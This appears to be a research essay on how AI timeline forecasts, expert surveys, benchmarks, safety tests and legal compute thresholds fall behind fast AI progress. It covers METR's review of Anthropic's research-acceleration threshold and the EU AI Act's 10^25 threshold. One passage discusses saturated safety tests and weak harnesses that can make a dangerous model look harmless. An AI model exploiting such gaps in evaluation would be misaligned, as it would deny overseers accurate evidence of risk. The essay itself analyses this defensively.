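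AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal as wanting "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" and finding neither. The forecasters answered that they had never asked people to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence themselves. Lifland's later median of 2030 shows this, but using other evidence also means that their final dates rest heavily on judgment, which was titotal's complaint. They later conceded much of the technical point. The August update calls disagreement about the curve's shape a huge weakness of relying on time horizons, because it can lead to "vastly different predictions".

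Forecasters also use their judgment to adjust the forecasting model's results. In August Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Lifland again moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He recalled that doing so had served him well with the first model, whose forecast of December 2028 now looked too early to him. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company with one would presumably have little need for human programmers, so his new forecast implied that December 2028 had been too late.

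This doesn't show that the original forecasting model was sound, because a faulty calculation can produce a good date by luck. Titotal's criticism doesn't show that the date was wrong, either. Titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, saying it would only encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that would work despite extreme uncertainty. That is sensible, but such plans often cost more, and a government deciding how much to spend on them still needs some idea of how likely the early dates are.

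Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors," an older model that estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI, failed for a simpler reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that it came close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. After five years, that error alone makes its estimate of available computing power about 65 times too low. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input. Replacing the 30% figure as soon as better estimates existed would have helped, whereas drawing the curve carefully would not have.

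### Updating, or moving the target

Cotra's case supports frequent revision. A forecaster who learns that an important input is wrong should change the forecast, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. It also publishes its inputs, so anyone can replace them and see how the date changes.

Zvi thinks the group should have made many of the November changes months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how quickly they were working. He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. His criticism is partly hindsight, since companies have an interest in exaggerating their progress and it was reasonable to wait for an outside estimate. But if the information was public, a good forecast should have included a more than 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up.

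Frequent revision can also make a forecast almost impossible to refute. Lifland's August distribution for the arrival of an automated coder had a tenth of its probability before June 2027 and a tenth after October 2070, so arrival in either 2029 or 2060 would fall within that range. By the time a predicted date passes, the forecaster may already have replaced it. The predicted event has also changed from superhuman coder to automated coder to superhuman AI researcher, and since August a deliberate slowdown would excuse a missed date.

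The group could remedy this by choosing an event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028, and publishing its probability at every update under the same definition. The direction of each revision should then be unpredictable. If outsiders can regularly tell that the next one will move the date earlier, the forecasters are reacting too slowly, as Zvi alleges.

The size of the revisions also helps show whether a forecaster is updating correctly. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly, the squared changes, including the final move to 0% or 100%, add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. A forecast that goes from 50% to 30%, 60%, 40% and then 100% when the event happens has a total of 0.53, about twice as much. One such total could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals are usually that high is reacting to noise, and one whose totals are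 usually far below p(1 − p) updates too little. Checking this takes dozens of questions, and most of them would have to be about the near future.

In January 2026, AI Futures Project (2026) invited predictions of that year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Scoring each old version of the forecasting model on such questions, alongside a simple extrapolation with a constant doubling time, would show whether the model predicts better than the extrapolation. The forecasters have already reported one clear miss themselves, a forecast that gave a chance of less than 4% to something that then happened.

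Tracking how wide the distributions are would also help. One of the forecasters said in a reply on AI Futures Project's site that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty, "or else we're messing something up". He added that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if the dates moved later.

The November forecast is much easier to test than the earlier ones, because all its authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive within about a year. They also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if governments and companies take that advice, the forecast can't be tested.

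## Surveys and forecasting questions overtaken by events

Lifland and Kokotajlo can revise their median forecasts within weeks because only a handful of people have to agree. A survey of thousands of researchers depends less on any one person's judgment but takes longer. Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, collected answers from AI researchers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

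### Answers from December 2024

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. It asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The dates in the table come from Portfolio, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the project's page about earlier surveys.

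| Survey | Respondents | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

A survey of this size can be published in less than 21 months. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) dates the previous round to October 2023, and its results were published on 5 January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). But on 31 October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still listed the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon". When Sarma and colleagues wrote their study for RAND in early 2026, the latest median they could give from a large survey was 2047, although the researchers who said 2042 had answered more than a year earlier.

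When the survey was conducted in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of about 40 minutes by METR's estimate. By the time the answers were published, METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 24 times as long, and GPT-6 Astra had saturated the hardest part of FrontierMath. The respondents knew about none of this. Many of them probably also knew less than the leading companies did in 2024. Portfolio reports that researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented because they publish less at the six venues than they used to.

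The median forecast shifted five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. At that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by September 2026. This is only a rough guess, because AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time and the median moved much more slowly between 2016 and 2022.

Other surveys from 2026 give conflicting dates. In the spring, a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. That should be easier than AI Impacts' target because it excludes physical labour, yet the date is eight years later. In October, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, which puts the median at around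 2029. Cybernews used a looser definition and a small sample.

AI Impacts' respondents again gave a much later date for the automation of all occupations (2098) than for machines that do every task (2042). The gap was 56 years, down from 69 in the 2023 survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap, which is far larger than any error the delay is likely to have caused.

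### Forecasts that came true too soon

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that gave the median of 2050. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the starting value as 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

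On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and the forecasts of 91% of the experts.

The experts' forecast of growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but several newer estimates were close to four months, which would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. The experts may have relied on an old trend or expected progress to slow.

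The starting value was also out of date. Mythos Preview dates from early 2026, so some of the growth the panel was trying to forecast had probably happened before the survey opened. METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model, or may not measure it at all, so the panel was partly forecasting METR's publication schedule.

The same experts' median forecast for reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Together with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, this implies that each later doubling would take nearly three years. Progress would have to slow very sharply for 2030 to be right, because Mythos Preview's result in May was only 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would reach eight hours in February 2027, and at one every four months, it would do so in late October 2026.

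The panel had already made a similar mistake about programming. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

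The institute concludes that the median expert had substantially underestimated progress, but cautions that the benchmark's problems change and later scores may be lower. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate is about 15% to 58%. The score is good evidence that 14% was too low for 2026, but weaker evidence that AI models had reached the level the experts expected for 2030.

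This question also favours high outcomes because it counts the best score, so one unusually easy set of problems can raise the result permanently. For the same reason, the institute says the result will be at least 33% even if AI models do worse on later problems. Forecasters should have allowed for this, and perhaps some did, since a quarter of the superforecasters predicted 60% or more by 2030.

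People have underestimated AI on benchmarks for years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The best AI model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva reached 50.3%, about the level forecast for 2025.

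*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey from the end of 2024 that asked people to forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. Some people answered before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, and their median forecast was out of date before 2025 began. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts, so the survey's overall median depended partly on how many people had answered before the announcement.

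*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the chance is the same in each of the 15 years, that is about 6% a year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the proof holds up, the event happened in the first of those 15 years. The announcement also came just as the survey for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) was about to be sent out.

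### A target that gets stranger with age

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. One of its best-known questions is when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, one integrated system, rather than several programs joined together, has to meet four conditions. These looked like a reasonable mix when Metaculus opened the question in 2020, but they have aged differently.

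| Condition | What has become of it |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, by convincing judges in a text conversation that it is human | Obscure: the competition last ran in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a substitute |
| Score at least 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test of common sense | Easy: on Ho and colleagues' curve, GPT-5 should score about 93% |
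| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | The score is easy, but the limit on training is almost untestable because companies don't publish their training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Obscure: developers have little reason to test a general AI model on it |

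An AI model could therefore be far more capable than the people who wrote the question had in mind and still not settle it. To settle the question, someone would have to run an old-fashioned Turing test and an Atari experiment, then persuade Metaculus to accept a model that has probably seen hundreds of practice exams.

This could make the median move later while AI improves. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the question will resolve in 2025 or 2026, 30% for 2027 or 2028, and 40% for later. The median is in the spring of 2028. If the question is still open at the end of 2026, the first 30% is gone, and the chance for 2027 or 2028 rises to 43% (30 out of the remaining 70). The median is now after 2028, although the forecaster has learned nothing bad about AI, and the question may still be open because nobody has run the tests.

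That is a hypothesis about how forecasters behave, and a later median could also mean that they expect slower progress. To tell which, one could ask them separately when an AI model will be able to meet each condition and when Metaculus will declare that one has. Over a longer period, forecasts have clearly moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's weak and strong versions of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, even where the conditions include robotics.

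### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is meant to last three years, with new questions every month. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

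Because the institute surveyed the same people again, it knows that some of them changed their minds, though about three quarters stayed within one point of their first answer. AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word but surveys new people, so some of the shift from 2059 to 2047 could reflect who replied.

A repeated panel also needs quick publication. AI Impacts had run four surveys by the end of 2024, but the results of the newest were unavailable for 21 months. It could have released the medians within weeks and the full analysis later. For time horizons, the institute could have asked its experts again on 12 May, the day after the survey closed, to find out how much METR's new result had changed their forecasts.

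### Finding a bias before it matters

A person's forecasts for next year may reveal a bias long before their forecast for 2042 can be checked. Steinhardt's forecasters had given figures for each of four years, so he learned within a year that their figures were far too low. The results on LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons arrived even faster. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts also included nearer milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports at least a 50% chance that AI would do each of these by 2028: build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's, and fine-tune a language model by itself. Scoring those answers would be one way to judge how far to trust the survey's date of 2047.

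*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a larger test from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 169 people who made forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how well AI would do on MATH and two other benchmarks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that they had overestimated climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't fully explain their low AI forecasts.

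Correcting every long-range forecast by the size of these errors would be a mistake. The institute doesn't know whether people who are accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. The misses aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good AI model can beat the forecasts on several benchmarks in the same week. Being wrong about benchmarks also doesn't necessarily mean being wrong about jobs or laws, so testing forecasts of economic effects requires questions about those effects that resolve soon.

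### Conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different policies. They point out that an official who hears that some event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Attaching a condition to a forecast can also keep it meaningful after circumstances change. If a forecaster predicted a date assuming no pause, and governments then agreed on one, the forecast would still show what the forecaster had expected without a pause, though nobody could score it.

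The institute's May panel would have been more useful if it had also asked a question conditional on the next measurement, such as "If an AI model reaches three hours by June, when will one reach eight?" The experts' answers would then have been ready when METR published its result.

But readers often drop the condition. The institute's date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The unconditional median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts gave 2050 for the 50% point and 2065 for the 75% point, so the unconditional median is around 2057. A newspaper that reports 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were.

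### Lasting quantities and people who judge them

Replacing a named benchmark with a quantity that has no ceiling, such as the time horizon, avoids saturation, but somebody still has to measure that quantity. METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the results now depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's correction in March changed results by up to 20%. Another change that large could decide the panel's question, because Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was only 9% below the experts' forecast. The chart Naam used shows the same model at about four hours, above that forecast.

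A question about time horizons should therefore specify the version of METR's tasks and how it will be resolved if METR corrects a result, replaces the tasks or skips an AI model. Even then, it might become impossible to answer, as parts of the Metaculus question nearly have.

A panel of experts can deal with problems the question's writer didn't foresee. The institute's definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody will run that test across every occupation, so the question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such an AI exists. A panel like this could also excuse an AI model from playing Montezuma's Revenge, or ignore a few practice exams in its training data.

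But people are then forecasting the panel's opinion rather than AI itself, and the two could differ widely. In the Cybernews poll, just over a fifth of respondents thought artificial general intelligence had arrived. If opinion on the institute's panel divides in a similar way, a majority could form years after the first members are convinced. The members' standards may also drift, like those of the people who score METR's newer tasks.

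The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios for 2030, but its first report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. If every expert is sure that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario, they put the chance that most of the panel will choose it at zero, not 23%. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from titotal and others, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

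### Forecasters that can run every day

An AI model can repeat a forecast every morning at little cost. On 9 May an automated forecaster with access to the news could have taken account of METR's new result, while the median expert's answer was fixed for the rest of that survey. But in a test by Metaculus, the best automated forecasters were less accurate than professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers 173 automated forecasters and 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the comparison is based on their answers.

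In earlier tests, automated forecasters did not steadily catch up with the professionals. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), they were 11.3 points behind on Metaculus's scale in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.0 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may not have widened. Some papers claim that AI already matches superforecasters, but they test it on past events, and information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

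ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, avoids this by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark collects new questions and outcomes every night. Most of the outcomes so far concern the near future, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in pointing this out, but the point follows from the benchmark's design, because questions about 2030 can't have answers yet. There is therefore little evidence that automated forecasters are good at long-range forecasts about AI.

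An automated forecast also goes out of date unless someone runs it again. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists automated political forecasts next to answers to an expert survey, with a date for each. One company's automated forecasts came from 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so the experts had up to six weeks more news to draw on.

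## Safety tests and legal thresholds overtaken by newer systems

Companies and governments also use measurements to decide when an AI model needs stricter precautions. If a measurement is out of date, the precautions may come too late. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". The report covered AI models up to 15 July. When METR published its review on 5 November, Anthropic had already finished training at least two more models.

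The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy ties plans for security and monitoring to it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to make two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic compares its progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has reached without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold can also be met if Anthropic expects such a doubling but has not yet observed one.

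### What METR examined

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of an 11-week study that ran from mid-August to late October. According to Zvi, who quotes it at length, METR saw benchmark scores, figures on training computation and algorithms, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

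The scores included three AI models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Adding these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Zvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

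METR's overall estimate for October 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, is about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR's researchers did not all agree, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Progress was already fast in the period METR used for comparison. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed it to AI models that reason at length. On the ECI, the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024. If that doubling and METR's estimate are both right, Anthropic is now improving its AI models almost four times as fast as the frontier advanced before 2024. Anthropic's policy doesn't allow a comparison with that slower period, because it requires the new pace to be double the fastest earlier one.

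### Other explanations for the speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

On Ord's reading, the jump was worth about half a year of progress at the old pace, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. The two estimates predict quite different results for the following year but are hard to tell apart over a few months. Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 within roughly three months. In that time, the faster rate produces only six weeks' more progress, measured at the old pace, than the slower one, and noise in the scores could easily hide that difference.

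METR has evidence against a simple version of Ord's explanation. It saw Anthropic's training figures and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. One unusually large run could still skew a short trend, even if computation grew steadily on average. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. They may be right, but Ord is not allowed to see that evidence, so he can't respond to it.

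Higher spending is another possible cause of faster progress. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose nearly fourfold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. This increase doesn't by itself explain a faster pace, though. If each doubling of computation adds the same amount of capability, costs that double every year produce steady progress, and progress speeds up only if the doublings come closer together. The costs also include running Claude for customers, and Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold over the same period.

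METR's finding on training computation does not rule out that Anthropic spent more on experiments and on AI agents. Spending on agents would fit METR's explanation, because it pays for AI's contribution. Spending on larger experiments would be an alternative explanation, and the published evidence is too limited to judge how much it contributed.

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. The timing is weaker evidence for AI's role than it sounds, because METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic is fairly confident that those other causes explain that year's speed-up. Both think AI became more important later.

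Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are unreliable, as METR's first trial with developers showed. Even if they were correct, they would not mean that progress was 12 times as fast.

Suppose half of all progress comes from growth in training computation, which has not sped up, and the other half from research. Suppose also that the speed of research grows only with the square root of researchers' productivity, because experiments still need computers.

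| Researchers' productivity | Speed of research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These proportions are invented, but they show how a claim of 12 times could fit with METR's estimate of about 2, and why doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had met its threshold. In July, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated from the rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed, but in this example he could be right even if the overall pace had risen by only a fifth.

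Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its AI models are compared with other companies' models rather than with its own earlier ones. Anthropic may have been partly catching up. Nobody knows whether its models have also improved as quickly at work that is harder to grade.

### "Less than 2" and 1.97

Anthropic and METR published several seemingly contradictory statements within about three months. Some come from system cards, in which developers describe a new AI model's abilities and risks.

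| Date in 2026 | Conclusion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic: speed-up of less than 2 | the situation on 15 July |
| September | Anthropic: at least 1.5 | system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 5 November | METR: about 2 | the situation in October |
| 9 November | Anthropic: threshold not met, with some uncertainty | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic: threshold met | expected AI models and overall progress |

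Differences in date and subject explain most of this. A speed-up can grow from slightly under 2x in July to 2x by October. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single AI model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

The August statement is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, which is about 11 days short of two years' progress in one year.

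METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public claim was therefore probably true, but it gave readers no idea how close the call was, and "about 2, and possibly more" would have been a better summary.

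If the acceleration began in October 2025, METR's public estimate came 13 months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about two years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

### Why a passed test cannot reassure

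Before developers relied on the overall pace of research, they could often rule out a danger by testing an AI model on tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do. A model that failed was probably not dangerous, but developers learned less from a pass, because a real research project or cyberattack is usually harder than the test.

Suppose a developer tests a new AI model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. A harmless model passes 20% of the time when the test is new, but this rises to 90% as ordinary models improve.

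| | New test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous AI model passes | 95% | 95% |
| A harmless AI model passes | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 0.7% | 5% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 35% | 10.5% |

With the new test, it is very reassuring if a model fails and a serious warning if it passes. With the saturated test, almost every model passes, so the developer still thinks the model has about a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer has no new evidence of danger, but no longer has the evidence that used to justify lighter precautions.

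A low score on a safety test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. If a poor harness made a dangerous model fail the new test half the time, the chance that a model that failed was dangerous would be 6.5%, about nine times as high as in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol's early scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from a harness that deleted the model's reasoning after each move. A similar mistake in a safety test could make a dangerous model look harmless.

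Anthropic has already run short of useful tests of how well its models do AI research. According to a thread quoted in wunan's LessWrong post, one Anthropic system card reported that all the company's tests of this ability were close to saturation. The card also included a survey in which heavy users of the model reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean gain of over 3 times. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. The LessWrong discussion is sceptical of these figures, partly because of METR's first trial.

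A staff survey doesn't fully replace a test that an AI model can fail. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its assessment of the risk from automated research. METR criticised the survey's size, wording and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it could do all of it.

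That objection matters because the two dangers need different tests. An AI model that can't replace a research team may still double the team's pace. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the company's threshold, but Anthropic says in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model doesn't seem close to doing so. Even a perfect test of that ability would not have detected the acceleration METR found.

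By November, Anthropic was relying on a forecast. It decided it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future AI models and its overall progress, not what it had observed in current models. This is sensible for an early warning, since benchmark scores measure only what past research achieved. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. If it published those expectations, outsiders could at least check their accuracy later.

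### Eleven weeks of study, a new AI model every month or two

METR's study was quick compared with a clinical trial or an academic paper, but Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 during the study or shortly before it began. With a new internal model every month or two, a team that spent 11 weeks on each would fall steadily further behind.

METR's review of the August risk report appeared 16 weeks after the date the report covered. At twice the old pace, AI progresses as much in 16 weeks as it used to in more than seven months. METR could shorten the delay in future by repeating only the calculations, now that it has learned how to interpret the data. But it says that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, which suggests that a much shorter first study might have reached the wrong answer.

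A lighter review takes less time but covers less. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Reviewers with that little access can find gaps in a company's argument, but they can't tell whether the company has overlooked something in its own data.

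### A legal threshold that drifts

Lawmakers often prefer a threshold that a developer can calculate before testing the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as testing it, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

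The number of operations becomes a less reliable guide to what an AI model can do as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs a third as much computation for the same capability after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. Some estimates of the yearly improvement are much higher, so the last column shows a factor of ten.

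| Years later | Same capability, algorithms improve 3 times a year | Same capability, algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

After three years, an AI model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations could therefore be more capable than one just over the threshold at the start, and still be presumed safe enough to avoid the extra duties. At the slower rate, the threshold would have to halve about every seven and a half months to keep covering the same capability.

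A single legal threshold on training compute can't both target a fixed ability and cover only the frontier for long. Lawmakers who worry about a fixed ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, have to lower the threshold over time. Those who want to cover only the frontier may have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing and more ordinary AI models cross a fixed line.

The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold to take account of better algorithms or hardware through a delegated act, a rule it adopts without passing a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the new threshold would be out of date by a factor of 1.3 after three months and 1.7 after six, not counting the time needed to draft it. In July 2025,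 almost a year after the Act came into force, the Commission's guidelines for developers still used 10^25.

The Commission can also make exceptions for individual AI models without changing the threshold. It can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks those rules address. If a model is unusually efficient, applying the rules to it individually is probably better than changing the threshold for everyone. But somebody first has to notice the model and test it, which brings back the delays that a simple threshold was supposed to avoid.

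Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Developers can easily plan how much computation they will use, so they can usually give this notice before training ends. Anthropic's forecast of faster research is much less certain.

### Acting before the evidence is in

A numerical example can illustrate the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI product is dangerous, and that a dangerous product would cause 10 units of harm a month if left unregulated. A rule that removes the danger would itself cause 1 unit of harm a month, whether or not the product was dangerous. A good study would take 12 months to show whether the product is dangerous.

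A government that waits 12 months for the study loses 2 units a month on average, or 24 in all, while one that acts at once loses 12. If the study finds no danger, the government that waited can then avoid a useless rule, and this possibility reduces its loss by 0.8 units a month on average. At that rate, it takes 15 months to make up for the 12 extra units lost by waiting. If new AI models make the study useless within a year of its publication, the government loses more by waiting than it gains, even if the study was correct.

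In this example, adopting the rule now and repealing it if the study finds no danger costs less than either waiting or keeping the rule forever. This works only if governments repeal rules they no longer need and researchers can still study the product while the rule applies. A fixed expiry date would help with repeal. Waiting could be better if the rule cost more or the danger were much less likely.

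Governments also need new evidence more than once a year, which is why Bengio, Clare and Prunkl added an interim update to their annual review. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly editions. With updates every four months, it would only double between publications, not counting growth while each update is being written. An update takes less work than a full review because it needs to cover only what has changed, but it can't include evidence that nobody has collected.

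### Margins, retests and evaluators inside the company

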